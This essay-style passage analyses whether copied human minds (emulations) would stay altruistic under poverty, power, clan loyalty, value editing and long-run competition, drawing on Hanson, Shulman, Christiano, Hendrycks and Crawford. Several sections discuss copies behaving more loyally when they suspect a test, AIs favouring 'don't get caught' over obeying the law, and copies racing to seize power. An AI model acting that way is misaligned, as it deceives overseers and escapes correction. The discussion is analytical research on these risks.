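Someone could instead choose the first originals for their generosity. Even a mediocre test of altruism would find altruists much more reliably than selecting for productivity and relying on an accidental correlation between the two. If the test has a retest correlation of 0.55 and its errors are random, its scores have a correlation of about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with altruism itself. About 31% of the people in the top 1% of scores would then be in the top 1% for altruism. If ten originals were chosen from those top scorers, the chance that none would be in the top 1% for altruism is about 2%, compared with 90% for ten people chosen at random.

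Candidates would have a strong incentive to cheat on a test of altruism if passing it could get them copied a million times. Past sacrifices are harder to fake, especially those made before anyone knew they could lead to being emulated. In the United States alone, more people donate a kidney to a stranger over a decade than would need to be scanned for Hanson's emulation economy.

Selecting for altruism would mean accepting less productive originals, because few people are both strong altruists and superb workers. Suppose a programme wants a thousand originals from ten billion people, 1% of whom are strong altruists. Suppose also that it can identify them perfectly and that altruism is uncorrelated with productivity. Without the altruism requirement, it could take the most productive one in ten million. With the requirement, it would have to consider the most productive one in 100,000 and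 keep the 1% who qualify. Its originals would be about 0.9 standard deviations less productive on average. That gap might not matter to a government or to a company with a long head start, but in the competitive market that Hanson describes, rivals who ignored altruism could take most of the work.

Another proposal is to choose the first few batches for philosophical competence, so that people likely to notice and correct moral mistakes are in charge before anything becomes permanent. Philosophical competence is different from altruism, though. In 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared American ethics professors with other professors on matters such as giving to charity, voting and answering students' emails, and found that the ethicists behaved no better overall. Among the effective altruists Law and colleagues studied, the better reasoners weren't more generous with their income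 either. Selecting people for both good judgement and generosity would mean testing for each separately.

People chosen for philosophical skill or productivity would not represent humanity. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, about two-thirds accepted or leaned toward atheism, so a group chosen for philosophical skill would probably contain far fewer believers than the world does. Billions of religious people could reasonably object to a future run by copies of such a group, and their opposition might stop the programme. The organisers might also mistake agreement with their own opinions for competence. A group chosen for productivity would be at least as unrepresentative, but supporters of that approach could say that nobody had set out to exclude anyone.

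A lottery would address the objection about representation, but only 1% of the people chosen would be strong altruists, and about as many would be psychopaths. The organisers could screen the winners and reject the least altruistic tenth. That would raise the proportion of strong altruists only to 1.1%, but it would exclude most of the people most likely to do serious harm and leave nearly everyone else eligible.

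## How the values of copies could change after copying

Choosing generous people to copy would determine only what the copies are like at first. A copy might then live for centuries of subjective time in conditions its original never faced. It could become poor, gain power over others or come to care mainly about its own clan, and someone could edit it.

Some of these changes would affect how much a copy gives without affecting how much it cares. In the rule used earlier, someone helps a stranger whenever *w* × *R* > *C*, where *w* is the weight they give the stranger, *R* the benefit and *C* the cost. Poverty raises *C*, because a poor person misses each dollar more, but it may not change *w*. If *w* is unchanged, the copy would be generous again once it became richer, whereas more money wouldn't restore generosity lost through a fall in *w*.

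### Poverty and farming-era values

Hanson thinks strong social pressure once turned foragers into farmers who accepted hard work, hierarchy and religion. Wealth weakens that pressure, he argues, so people in rich countries have been drifting from their farming ancestors' values back to forager habits such as sharing, leisure and a taste for variety. He expects emulations to become more like farmers, because competition would push their wages down near subsistence.

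Hanson in effect predicts that farmer-like copies would show more altruism toward their group and less impartial altruism. In passages that Oesterheld quotes from Hanson's book, these copies value self-sacrifice, self-control and patriotism more than people in rich countries do today, but they push less for redistribution and are less bothered by violence toward foreigners, slaves and animals.

Hanson's emulations would be poor, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. If farmers held their values because they feared a bad harvest, low pay without that fear might not revive those values. Most copies would also be middle-aged or older, which Hanson expects to make them more trusting and agreeable. Values may also need time to shift. Hanson guesses that the era of emulations might last a year or two, which is one or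 two thousand years for a copy running at a thousand times human speed. But an employer who kept starting fresh copies from an old file would interrupt any shift.

Oesterheld adds that copies on low wages would have less to give than today's elites. The difference depends on how close their wages are to subsistence. In his book, Hanson puts wages within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation, while in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he says they would barely cover it. A copy earning four times its running costs could give away three-quarters of its pay and survive, while one earning 1% more than its costs could give away only about 1%.

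Copies might also suffer less than people, and Oesterheld suggests that those who suffer less may care less about others' suffering. But a copy of an adult would remember whatever its original had gone through. Few copies would have children, and he thinks this could make them more compassionate. He cites a 2014 paper by Michael Gilead and Nira Liberman, who found that thinking about caregiving made people more biased against outsiders when those outsiders seemed threatening. A copy that felt as protective of its clan as a parent does of a child might have the same bias.

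### Whether poorer people help less

If low pay reduces concern for strangers, poor people today should be less helpful than rich ones. The results mentioned earlier conflict on this. Paul Piff's suggested that poorer people are more helpful. But in Martin Korndörfer's larger surveys, reported in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, people of higher social class were mostly more likely to donate and gave a larger percentage of their family income.

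Surveys like these rely on people's own accounts of their giving. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided that problem by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment, in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. They put misaddressed envelopes through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households averaged about €2.5 million in wealth, and the poor ones about €27,000. Each semi-transparent envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either cash or a transfer card that only the grandson could use.

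| What the envelope held | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |

Some of the gap comes from financial pressure. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while rich households' return rate didn't change. Poor families presumably cared as much about a grandfather's letter in the third week as in the first, so this looks like a rise in *C* rather than a fall in *w*. A copy living near subsistence could be under this kind of pressure for its whole life.

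Even after Andreoni and colleagues adjusted for payday and the distance to a mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return the transfer cards. Education may explain part of that gap. In *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, researchers left letters around urban suburbs and found that helping varied with residents' education and occupation but not consistently with their economic resources. A copy keeps its original's education however little it earns, so low wages might reduce its altruism less than the Dutch comparison suggests.

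Pooled research finds much smaller differences. *Social class and prosociality* (Junhui Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory that poorer people help more because they have to share risks with their neighbours against the theory that richer people help more because they have more to help with. The results slightly favoured the second. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* gives the correlation between social class and helping as 0.079 when helping meant giving up real time or money, 0.065 in public and only 0.016 in private.

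Suppose, pessimistically, that the correlation of 0.079 is entirely causal and that copies fall from two SD above the average social class to two below. Their altruism would drop by 4 × 0.079, or about 0.32 SD, and the proportion of strong altruists would fall from 1% to 0.4%. With the correlation for private settings, where reputation matters less, the proportion would fall only to 0.84%.

Poorer people may also help in ways these measures miss. The Jerusalem Post's report on the pooled analysis suggests that they may be more generous within a close-knit community than toward strangers. Hanson predicts something similar for emulations.

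### Power over slower minds

Other copies might become extremely powerful, since they could think faster than any human and make as many duplicates of themselves as they could afford. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, disputes the idea that such a copy would be safe because it had human values, since Stalin had human values too. People can want things for themselves without wanting others to have them, and Dearnaley remarks that wanting them for others is rare enough to have a special name, love. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks and police, and he fears what would happen if a copy could outthink the police.

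Dearnaley imagines someone who uploads early and raises their IQ to 1,000, only to find that a copy with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. A virtual palace wouldn't satisfy such a ruler, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and they can't safely retire once they have made enough enemies. Even a very moral copy might become an autocrat who told everyone else how to live. Dearnaley therefore wants the law to be enforced by an AI that is smarter than any upload and cares only about others. He also wants a rule that all copies of one person share a single vote.

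Wyeth is more hopeful in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, where he claims that a typical copy would care "at least a little bit" about its original. If the copy came to rule the world, it would protect the original and try to stop its successors from harming her. He thinks some copies could serve their originals almost perfectly, at least at first. But he concedes that a copy would drift as its experiences diverged, and that it would have to keep studying the original to know what she wanted. Even a copy that began with near-perfect service would probably come to care about her only a little, or something worse.

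Both could be right, because Dearnaley asks whether a powerful copy would treat everybody well, while Wyeth asks whether it would look after one particular person. A copy of Stalin might be devoted to the original Stalin and terrible for everyone else. When a commenter warned about copying amoral executives and politicians, Wyeth answered that he would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so the others could band together against any sociopaths. That works only while no copy is far ahead of the rest, and Dearnaley expects a race in which one copy would get far ahead.

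The altruistic share depends on how much a powerful copy would give to strangers, which neither of them tries to estimate. Dearnaley considers an agent safe only if it has no self-interest at all, a standard no human meets. A copy that kept 90% of a galaxy and gave the rest to strangers would fail his test but still give away an enormous amount.

Experiments give some support to the worry that power corrupts. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had people act as leaders who decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could raise their own pay by choosing options that left the group with less in total. They did this more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. People who scored high on honesty did it less at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

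Serena Chen and colleagues found in 2001 that the effect depended on the person. They seated some students in a professor's chair to make them feel powerful, then let them divide a set of tasks between themselves and another person. Students who usually focused on other people's needs took on more of the work when they felt powerful, while those who kept track of favours took on less. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing many results that rely on such subtle cues, so the experiment with real money is better evidence. But it put people in charge of a few strangers' pay for only an hour, so it is limited evidence of how a copy might behave if it ruled a world of slower minds.

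If power exaggerates people's existing traits, very generous and very selfish copies could both become more common. Suppose, for illustration, that power lowers average altruism by a quarter of a standard deviation and widens the spread by a fifth. About 1.6% of powerful copies would then count as strong altruists, up from 1%, but 4.2% would be as selfish as the least altruistic 1% of people. The extra altruists might do a lot of good in a peaceful economy, but in a race that one copy can win outright, the extra selfish copies would probably matter more because they would be more willing to seize everything.

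### Loyalty to one's own copies

Shulman argues that competition would favour clans of copies whose members are willing to die for shared aims. A copy can be that unselfish and still do nothing to help strangers.

1. A clan whose members accept deletion can start each short task with a copy at its freshest. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.
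2. Such a clan can also improve faster. It could teach a million copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.
3. It can limit its own numbers. Copies with a valuable skill would normally multiply until their pay fell to the cost of hardware, but a clan with shared aims could hold back and keep the profits without relying on patents.
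4. Once wages are close to hardware costs, even a modest advantage lets the clan outbid others for the computers they run on. Copies who refuse deletion can then no longer afford to exist.

A government could ban these practices, but a country that allowed them might overtake it within months if economies doubled every few weeks. Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would not start such a war. A population of self-sacrificing copies could treat the losses as routine deletions, then use captured resources to build new hardware and replace the dead.

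The clan gets the whole benefit of its members' sacrifices, so competition favors loyalty to the clan but not kindness to anyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that its members' willingness to be deleted makes a clan 20% more productive. The clan could give a tenth of its output to strangers and still outbid ordinary copies, since it would keep 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times their output. But an equally productive clan that gave nothing away could outbid it.

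Clan members might also deliberately strengthen their loyalty. Shulman describes an emulation, A, who cares only about her own future selves and is about to be copied as B and C. Since she cares equally about both, she would want them to care equally about each other, so she has a reason to train or edit them until they do. She has no such reason to make them care about anyone else's copies. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, and thinks they would need strong policies against nepotism.

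However, some copies may accept deletion because they don't regard it as death, not because they are altruistic. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Competition could fill the world with copies who don't regard deletion as death, without making copies any kinder.

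The shared aims could also be impartial. A clan copied from a kidney donor might sacrifice itself for distant strangers as readily as another clan would for profit. Regularly replacing its members from a saved file would leave them little time to change their minds. Shulman notes that the same method could staff a police force that protects a liberal constitution or one that maintains a permanent tyranny. He thinks people might do best to select, test and cultivate benevolent early emulations, which could then form such clans.

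### Editing a copy's values

Hanson expects brains to remain too poorly understood for engineers to make more than a limited set of tweaks. He thinks these would be more likely to weaken an inclination, such as the wish to have children, than to remove an ability. But concern for strangers is also a matter of degree, so such tweaks might affect it too. Drugs can apparently change how much people will pay to spare a stranger pain, and a tweak that imitated such a drug might be among the easier ones to make.

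Making copies kinder would raise the altruistic share because they would give away more of what they own. Obedient copies would do what their owner wants, so a billion of them with a selfish owner might give nothing. Competition could also force everyone to edit their copies. If an edit makes copies more productive but might also change their values, Shulman expects clans that refuse the risk to lose out.

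Bradley and Saad make a detailed ethical case against editing copies to suit their makers. In their story, the company that builds Emma makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has a thought it dislikes, until she stops having it. The company also deletes her belief that humans shouldn't dominate AI, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. One stage lasts about ten million years for her but just under two calendar years. Bradley and Saad accuse the company of wrongly creating, destroying, hurting, deceiving, brainwashing, spying on, exploiting, confining, stunting and disenfranchising her. They add that a mind like hers may suffer harms that no human can imagine.

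Even if Emma ends up happy to serve the company, her consent comes too late to justify the long, manipulative training that produced it. Bradley and Saad compare her with Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to want, above all, to dive into the sun for science. Perhaps launching Sun Probe doesn't wrong it, though they are not sure. But Sun Probe has had its wishes from the start, whereas Emma's makers have to change hers through training. Bradley and Saad also point out that doctors demand much stronger evidence of informed consent from someone donating a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment for her own benefit. Emma's treatment isn't mainly for her benefit either, and the company has deceived her too thoroughly for her consent to be informed.

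Others would defend such editing as the lesser evil. One commenter on Dearnaley's essay would accept experimenting on an upload if humanity's survival depended on it, while admitting that the idea is dystopian. Companies might similarly argue that if they hold back, less ethical rivals will win. Bradley and Saad answer that companies that reason this way help create the race they use as an excuse, and that people have often appealed to the greater good to justify atrocities against outsiders.

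But a ban on all editing would be hard to defend. Bradley and Saad themselves say that Emma is stunted partly by limits on her ability to change her own values. People already try to change their characters through therapy, medication and religion. A woman who wished she cared more about strangers could request the edit before her scan, before any engineer had altered her wishes. She could also talk to a trial copy that already had the edit, and so learn more than most people know before a life-changing decision. The trial copy would also need to have agreed to the risk and to what should happen to it if the edit went badly.

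Poverty could make a copy's consent to being edited meaningless. If employers hired only copies that had been edited to be loyal, and unemployed copies couldn't pay for their hardware, a copy that refused the edit would stop running. A law that let copies edit themselves but stopped employers from requiring it would reduce that pressure. Storing the unedited version would let someone check what the edit had done.

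### Comparing a copy with its earlier self

Testers could start up a stored earlier version and offer it the same choices as the later copy, which nobody can do with a human being. Standard checks on digital files would show whether anyone had altered the stored version. If the later copy gave less than the earlier one, testers could learn why by swapping the two versions' circumstances.

| Why the later copy gives less | Earlier version, placed in the later copy's circumstances | Later copy, returned to its earlier circumstances |
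|---|---|---|
| It has become poor | Also gives less | Gives as much as it used to |
| It cares less about strangers | Gives as much as it used to | Still gives less |

A copy that power had corrupted could fit either row, depending on whether the corruption outlasted the power.

Small changes would take many tests to detect. About 30 results from each version would usually reveal a drop of half an SD, as in the earlier comparison of copies with their originals, but a drop of a tenth of an SD would take about 700 from each. Testers would have to use states saved on different days, because restarting the same file would repeat the same mood. They should also compare the copy with its oldest version, not just a recent one. If a copy lost 0.01 SD of altruism a month, detecting one month's change would take about 70,000 tests of each version. After ten years, the copy would have lost 1.2 SD,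 and five tests of each version would be enough.

The copies might guess that they were being tested. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. They would then suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, and behave especially loyally. A stranger begging for help might be unusual enough, so both versions could seem more generous in the tests than they were. The later copy would also have had more practice at recognising tests, which could hide a real decline in generosity.

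Even a clear difference between the earlier and later versions wouldn't show which had better values. Wyeth says that people usually approve of how their values have changed, but a commenter replied that this is mostly because they judge the change by their current values. The earlier version would favour its own values for the same reason. The later version might also have a good reason to give less, such as learning that its favourite charity didn't work.

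Each comparison would involve starting up a mind, misleading it about its situation and probably deleting it afterwards. Bradley and Saad's objections to deception and destruction would apply here too, unless the copy had agreed to such tests in advance.

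## Whether altruists would gain or lose influence over the long run

Even if copies keep their values perfectly and a generous clan stays generous for a million years, the clan could end up with almost no influence if other clans grow faster, or with nearly all of it if they grow more slowly. In the formula for the altruistic share, this difference in growth affects *k*, the relative weight of altruists among copies. Writers on the far future disagree about whether competition would push *k* toward zero, leave it near 1 or raise it far above 1.

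### The case for pessimism

Competition has led to outcomes that most people didn't want before. Assadi gives the example of farming in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farmers got more food from the same area of land than foragers did, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

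Digital minds could evolve much faster than farming societies did. Those that concentrated better or feared failure more would get more work, and so be copied more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about such futures in 2004 and later raised the extreme case of digital minds losing consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. Hanson applied similar reasoning to space settlement in 1998. Settlers who use resources for anything except making more settlers might gradually lose out to those who don't. This kind of competition seems likely to remove concern for strangers.

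Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI as it shapes animals. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Clans of copied brains would meet all three conditions, and each generation would resemble the last far more closely than any animal's does.

Hendrycks expects the result to be selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads one's own kind at the expense of others, whatever the motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for sparing the cubs wouldn't last long. Companies might unintentionally produce a similar effect. An AI with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", so the less scrupulous AI will tend to do better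 and spread.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts that selection will operate, but he thinks it will stop favouring selfishness once minds can plan far ahead and pass on their values exactly. His argument has five steps.

1. Anyone who cares about the far future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever the resources are for. Someone who wants a universe of happy people would be foolish to start making people happy while a rival filled the universe with copies of himself. She would expand too, or join others in stopping him, and pursue her own goal later.
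2. Animals can't plan like this. They act on drives that look only a short way ahead, so the animals that spread are those with a drive to multiply.
3. People plan better, but their children are poor copies of their values. A charitable foundation has the same trouble. It can grow only by hiring, and the new staff slowly pull it back toward the values of the people available to hire.
4. Minds that can copy their values exactly don't have this problem. Each generation can decide what the next will want, and those who care most about the future will put the most effort into deciding.
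5. Selection therefore favours patience. The most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared, today, about what happens in a thousand years.

Patient people could come to own most wealth by saving more than others do. Suppose, using invented rates, that everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth after inflation. Most people spend 4% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 1%, while a patient minority spends 1%, so its wealth grows by 4%. If the minority starts with 1% of all wealth, it will own about 16% after a century and 78% after two.

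A patient person who also gave away 3% of her wealth every year would not get richer relative to others. The altruists who gain influence in Christiano's scenario are those who put off giving, whereas the organ donors and effective altruists in Law and colleagues' study had already given. Their gifts could still increase altruists' influence, for example by persuading others to become altruists, but money given away no longer earns returns for the giver.

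Because Christiano's conclusion is about patience, he still has to guess what patient people want. He expects their long-term wishes to resemble the moral views people profess today, and to be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, but probably not 1,000. He admits he is generalising mostly from academics and intellectuals. In *Altruism*, Caleiro (2021) is also hopeful, concluding from biology, anthropology and game theory that altruism can work on a large scale for the foreseeable future.

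Part of the disagreement with Hendrycks is about what "selfish" means. During the competition, Christiano's patient altruist spreads her own kind to her rivals' detriment, which makes her selfish in Hendrycks's sense. She is an altruist in the sense used here only because of how she plans to use what she gains.

But Hendrycks's point about the law still holds under the new definition. A planner can keep a goal by pursuing it later, but can't keep a scruple that way, because refusing to cheat means giving up an advantage every time there is a chance to cheat. Competition might therefore favour altruists who are willing to lie and steal until they have won, rather than those who refuse to. It is doubtful that someone could behave like that for centuries and still care about strangers at the end, especially if power changes people as the earlier experiments suggest.

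### A race between the stars

In 2012, Shulman gave an example in which two civilisations start spreading through empty space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians' goal slowed them down much, the Locusts would take nearly everything.

Shulman thinks it would hardly slow the Eudaimonians. Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, which would build and launch more probes at each star they reached. Each probe would need an AI, star charts and a huge library of technical knowledge, perhaps many millions of terabytes of data. An instruction to start creating happy lives after the race might add a billionth to that. Since most of a probe would be engines, fuel and machinery, the instruction might reduce its speed by only a trillionth. When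 the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite strikes and uneven gaps between stars would affect their progress far more.

Even a difference of a trillionth would decide a race that went on forever, but this race has to end after some billions of light-years because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

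Both sides might still waste a great deal on the way, which Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. Racers might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets that gave them a tiny chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would do some of this too, for fear of losing even more. But they would gain less and less from it as unclaimed space ran out, and they would have no reason to dismantle the last systems they reached.

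Hanson agreed that a civilisation could compete hard and then stop, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. That answer is less reassuring if copied human brains run the probes, because the copies would have the same self-control as their originals.

Another commenter challenged three of Shulman's assumptions.

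- *The goal never mutates.* If some probes dropped the goal and spread slightly faster, they could take over the frontier. Shulman expected computers to prevent nearly all such mutations.
- *Settlers can defend what they have.* Otherwise they would have to spend everything on weapons. Shulman pointed to the enormous distances between stars, though he conceded that the need for defence could interfere with plans lasting trillions of years. Settlers could instead use up their resources quickly.
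- *Someone will pay for it.* The people who launch the probes would get nothing from happy lives in distant galaxies. Shulman replied that launching any probes takes a huge collective effort, and few people would rally behind machines that did nothing except multiply.

On Earth, the cost of altruism could be much higher than a trillionth. Suppose an altruistic clan gives away some of its income and so grows 1% more slowly than its rivals, completing 99 doublings in the time they complete 100. Its size relative to theirs will have halved.

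Growth in size can't continue forever, which limits how far the altruists could fall behind. About 176 doublings would turn a kilogram of computers into the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. By then the rivals' size relative to the altruists would have increased by a factor of about 3.4. If the altruists grew 10% more slowly, the factor would be about 200,000. So altruists could probably give small gifts during this growth without falling far behind, but not large ones, unless the gifts also helped the altruists grow.

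### Protecting values from copying errors

Both Christiano's argument and Shulman's example depend on values lasting. Biological reproduction introduces many errors in each generation, whereas computers can find and repair errors in stored data. The simplest method is to keep three copies of a file, compare them regularly and, wherever one differs from the other two, change it to match them. If each copy of a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the chance that at least two of the three flip is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that a majority flips is about one in a hundred quadrillion.

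Assadi adds that an AI could respond to physical threats to its computers, needn't age or die, and could return to an earlier state if its goals drifted. Human societies change their values partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Copies that never died would lack that cause of change.

Error correction protects a stored file, but a working mind keeps changing. An emulation learns by adjusting its simulated synapses, and the same adjustments could make it less generous. Comparing files would show that something had changed, but not whether the copy had learned chemistry or stopped caring about strangers. A clan could freeze its values by restarting from an old file, but it would lose whatever its members had learned since. It could also let an old version approve or veto major decisions, though this would slow it down somewhat.

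Preserving values doesn't help altruists more than anyone else, since a selfish clan could use the same software to stay selfish. Accurate copying also strengthens selection on values, because an advantage that comes from particular values no longer fades within a few generations.

### A model of competing groups

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the mix of types in a population changes:

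d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population, and *f*ᵢ is its propagation rate, or how fast it spreads by having descendants or winning converts. *f̄* is the population's average rate, weighted by each group's share. The left-hand side is how fast the group's share changes. The share grows if the group spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads more slowly.

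Crawford's main group, who can fairly be called "patient altruists", cares strongly about the far future and roughly shares Christiano's values. Suppose they start at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The average rate is 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.005, so the altruists' share initially grows by 0.01 × (1.5 − 1.005), or about half a percentage point per step. As their share grows, the average rises toward their own rate, and their share levels off near 100%. A step can be a year, a decade or any other period over which the rates seem realistic.

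The model also includes fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something terrible for it. Crawford gives them 0.2% of the population and a rate of 1.8. The table shows the patient altruists' share of the population, recomputed from his equation.

| Step | Altruists 1.1, others 1 | Altruists 1.5, others 1 | Altruists 1.5, fanatics 1.8, others 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
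| 5 | 1.6% | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 60% | 18% |
| 20 | 7% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 36% | Nearly 100% | 0.003% |

With rates of 1.1 and 1, the altruists reach 5% after about 17 steps. Crawford gives 7 steps, but his equation gives them only 2% by then. He also describes the rates as growth factors, which would mean that a group with a rate of 1.5 grows 1.5 times larger at each step. In that case, the altruists still take about 17 steps to reach 5%, but with a rate of 1.5 they have 37% after ten steps instead of 60%.

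When fanatics are present, the altruists' share of the population peaks at about 20% shortly after step 8. By then the fanatics make up half the population and have raised the average rate to 1.5, the same as the altruists' rate. After that, the altruists' share shrinks even if their numbers keep growing. (If the rates are growth factors, the peak is 28%, near step 12.) Either way, being more patient than most people doesn't help the altruists in the long run if an equally patient group spreads faster.

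Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. In another of his examples, he shows how steady growth can beat a series of short bursts. Altruists start at 5% of the population with a steady growth rate of 1.5, and ten fanatical groups share the other 95%. At each step, a different fanatical group has a rate of 2 while the other nine have 0.8. Each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over ten steps, by which time altruists make up about 95% of the population.

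Nobody has measured any of these rates, and there are arguments on both sides. Altruists may have more appealing ideas in peaceful times, and they may currently be closer to the forefront of technology. Fanatics offer a simple message and a strong identity, and Crawford notes that they have spread quickly during crises, as Nazism did in the 1930s. Fanatics may also have more influence per member, because they are more ready to seize power and silence opponents. But altruists may gain influence by judging situations more accurately and being more willing to compromise.

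Nazism and Maoism grew largely by recruitment. Accurate copying would make this harder, because a clan could use a saved file to restore any member it lost. Groups would then have to grow mainly by earning, copying or conquest. Fanatics would lose recruitment as one of their main advantages, but they would still be willing to use force.

### Patient people with other aims

Fanatics are an extreme example of a broader problem. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, grants that altruists may save more and perhaps have more children, and so gain influence over time. But people can also be patient because they are selfish or believe in a misguided ideology. Some selfish people, for example, might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

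People who care only about themselves currently have little reason to save for the year 3000, because they will be dead by then. A copy with good backups might still be alive, so it could save for that year on purely selfish grounds. Christiano says that preferences about oneself will die off "at least for a narrow conception of personal identity". If a copy regards every later member of its clan as itself, it can be as patient for selfish reasons as anyone is for altruistic ones. Clans of self-sacrificing copies can also care about the distant future, but only about their clan's part in it.

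So the size of *k* depends on how closely patience and impartial altruism are correlated. As with selection for productivity, even a weak correlation in either direction could change the proportion of strong altruists several-fold. But extreme selection for patience could by itself produce the overwhelming majority of altruists in Crawford's most favourable case only if the two traits are closely correlated.

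Forethought suggests that patient people could gain control of the future through trade, without centuries of saving, because some people mainly want goods soon and others don't mind waiting. Someone who values each year 5% less than the year before would value a million dollars in 200 years at about $35 today. A patient buyer could acquire a lot of the far future at such prices if some institution could enforce the contracts. But selfish, fanatical and altruistic buyers could all bid, which would drive up the price.

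### Decisions that come too early

Forethought points out that selection may not have time to work. If people make the most important decisions soon, and those decisions last, patient groups won't have grown much by then. In an economy that doubled every month, a clan that reinvested all its returns would complete 24 doublings in two years, while clans that spent a tenth of their returns would complete fewer than 22. If the first clan started with 1% of the wealth, it would end with only about 5%. Hanson guesses that the whole era of emulations might last no longer than two years.

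The table shows how much the timing of lock-in could matter. If altruists spread faster than everyone else, an early lock-in prevents most of the gains they would otherwise have made. If fanatics spread even faster than altruists, lock-in shortly after step 8 would be best for the altruists, and they would lose nearly all their gains if it came as late as step 20.

Selection could greatly raise or lower the altruistic share. Suppose that Crawford's initial 1% are also the strong altruists of the earlier yardstick, that wealth is proportional to numbers, and that the other inputs keep their middle values. The share that passes through copies would then be 0.2% with no selection, about 12% if values locked in at step 10 with altruists at 1.5 and no fanatics, and 0.0006% if values locked in at step 40 with fanatics present.

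Altruists might try to lock in their values before fanatics overtook them. Crawford doubts that altruists would act first, because they take large harms seriously, know their actions could have unexpected consequences, and suspect they would revise some of their values if they thought for longer. These are all good reasons to hesitate before doing something irreversible.

People with short-term aims hesitate less, and they can shape the future without meaning to. Crawford classes Donald Trump as such a person, and argues that his decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could still have had long-lasting effects. Similarly, a company that wanted only to win next year's contracts could fill the first data centres with copies of whoever was cheapest to scan, and later generations might be unable to reverse that choice.

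### Whether anyone will choose the future

Lock-in requires someone to have made a decision, but in Assadi's evolutionary future nobody decides the direction of the world as a whole. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent that future.

- A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but lead somewhere that people don't want to go.
- Governments or other powers could coordinate without a common ruler. Fishers in Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
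- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Remote islanders kept foraging for thousands of years because no farmers could reach them.

If none of these conditions holds, Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. Its probability would then be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

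where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance gets a minimum of 12.5%. Getting the figure below 1% would take about 78% confidence in every one of them. (These percentages are illustrations. Assadi doesn't defend a particular estimate, and any chance of extinction would reduce the total.)

Assadi suspects that competition is unusually weak today, when most people in rich countries live far above subsistence and many practices survive even though they put a country at a disadvantage. Technology changes so fast that a way of life suited to one level of it has little time to spread before the next level arrives. If progress eventually stops, the way of life suited to the final level will have enough time to spread. Population growth could also push incomes back down to subsistence, leaving people little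 to spend on anything but survival.

Better technology might help rivals coordinate. For example, they could jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, but each side would need to be sure the other hadn't tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard such tampering could be to detect. Entrants had to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked trustworthy but was designed to give false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had never built.

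A world government would make coordination easier, but it could also bring global tyranny. Assadi cites Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state might be exceptionally stable, because its rulers and subjects would have no outside world to compare it with. Both its generosity and *k* would depend on who its few rulers were. It also might not last, and even a million years is only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left.

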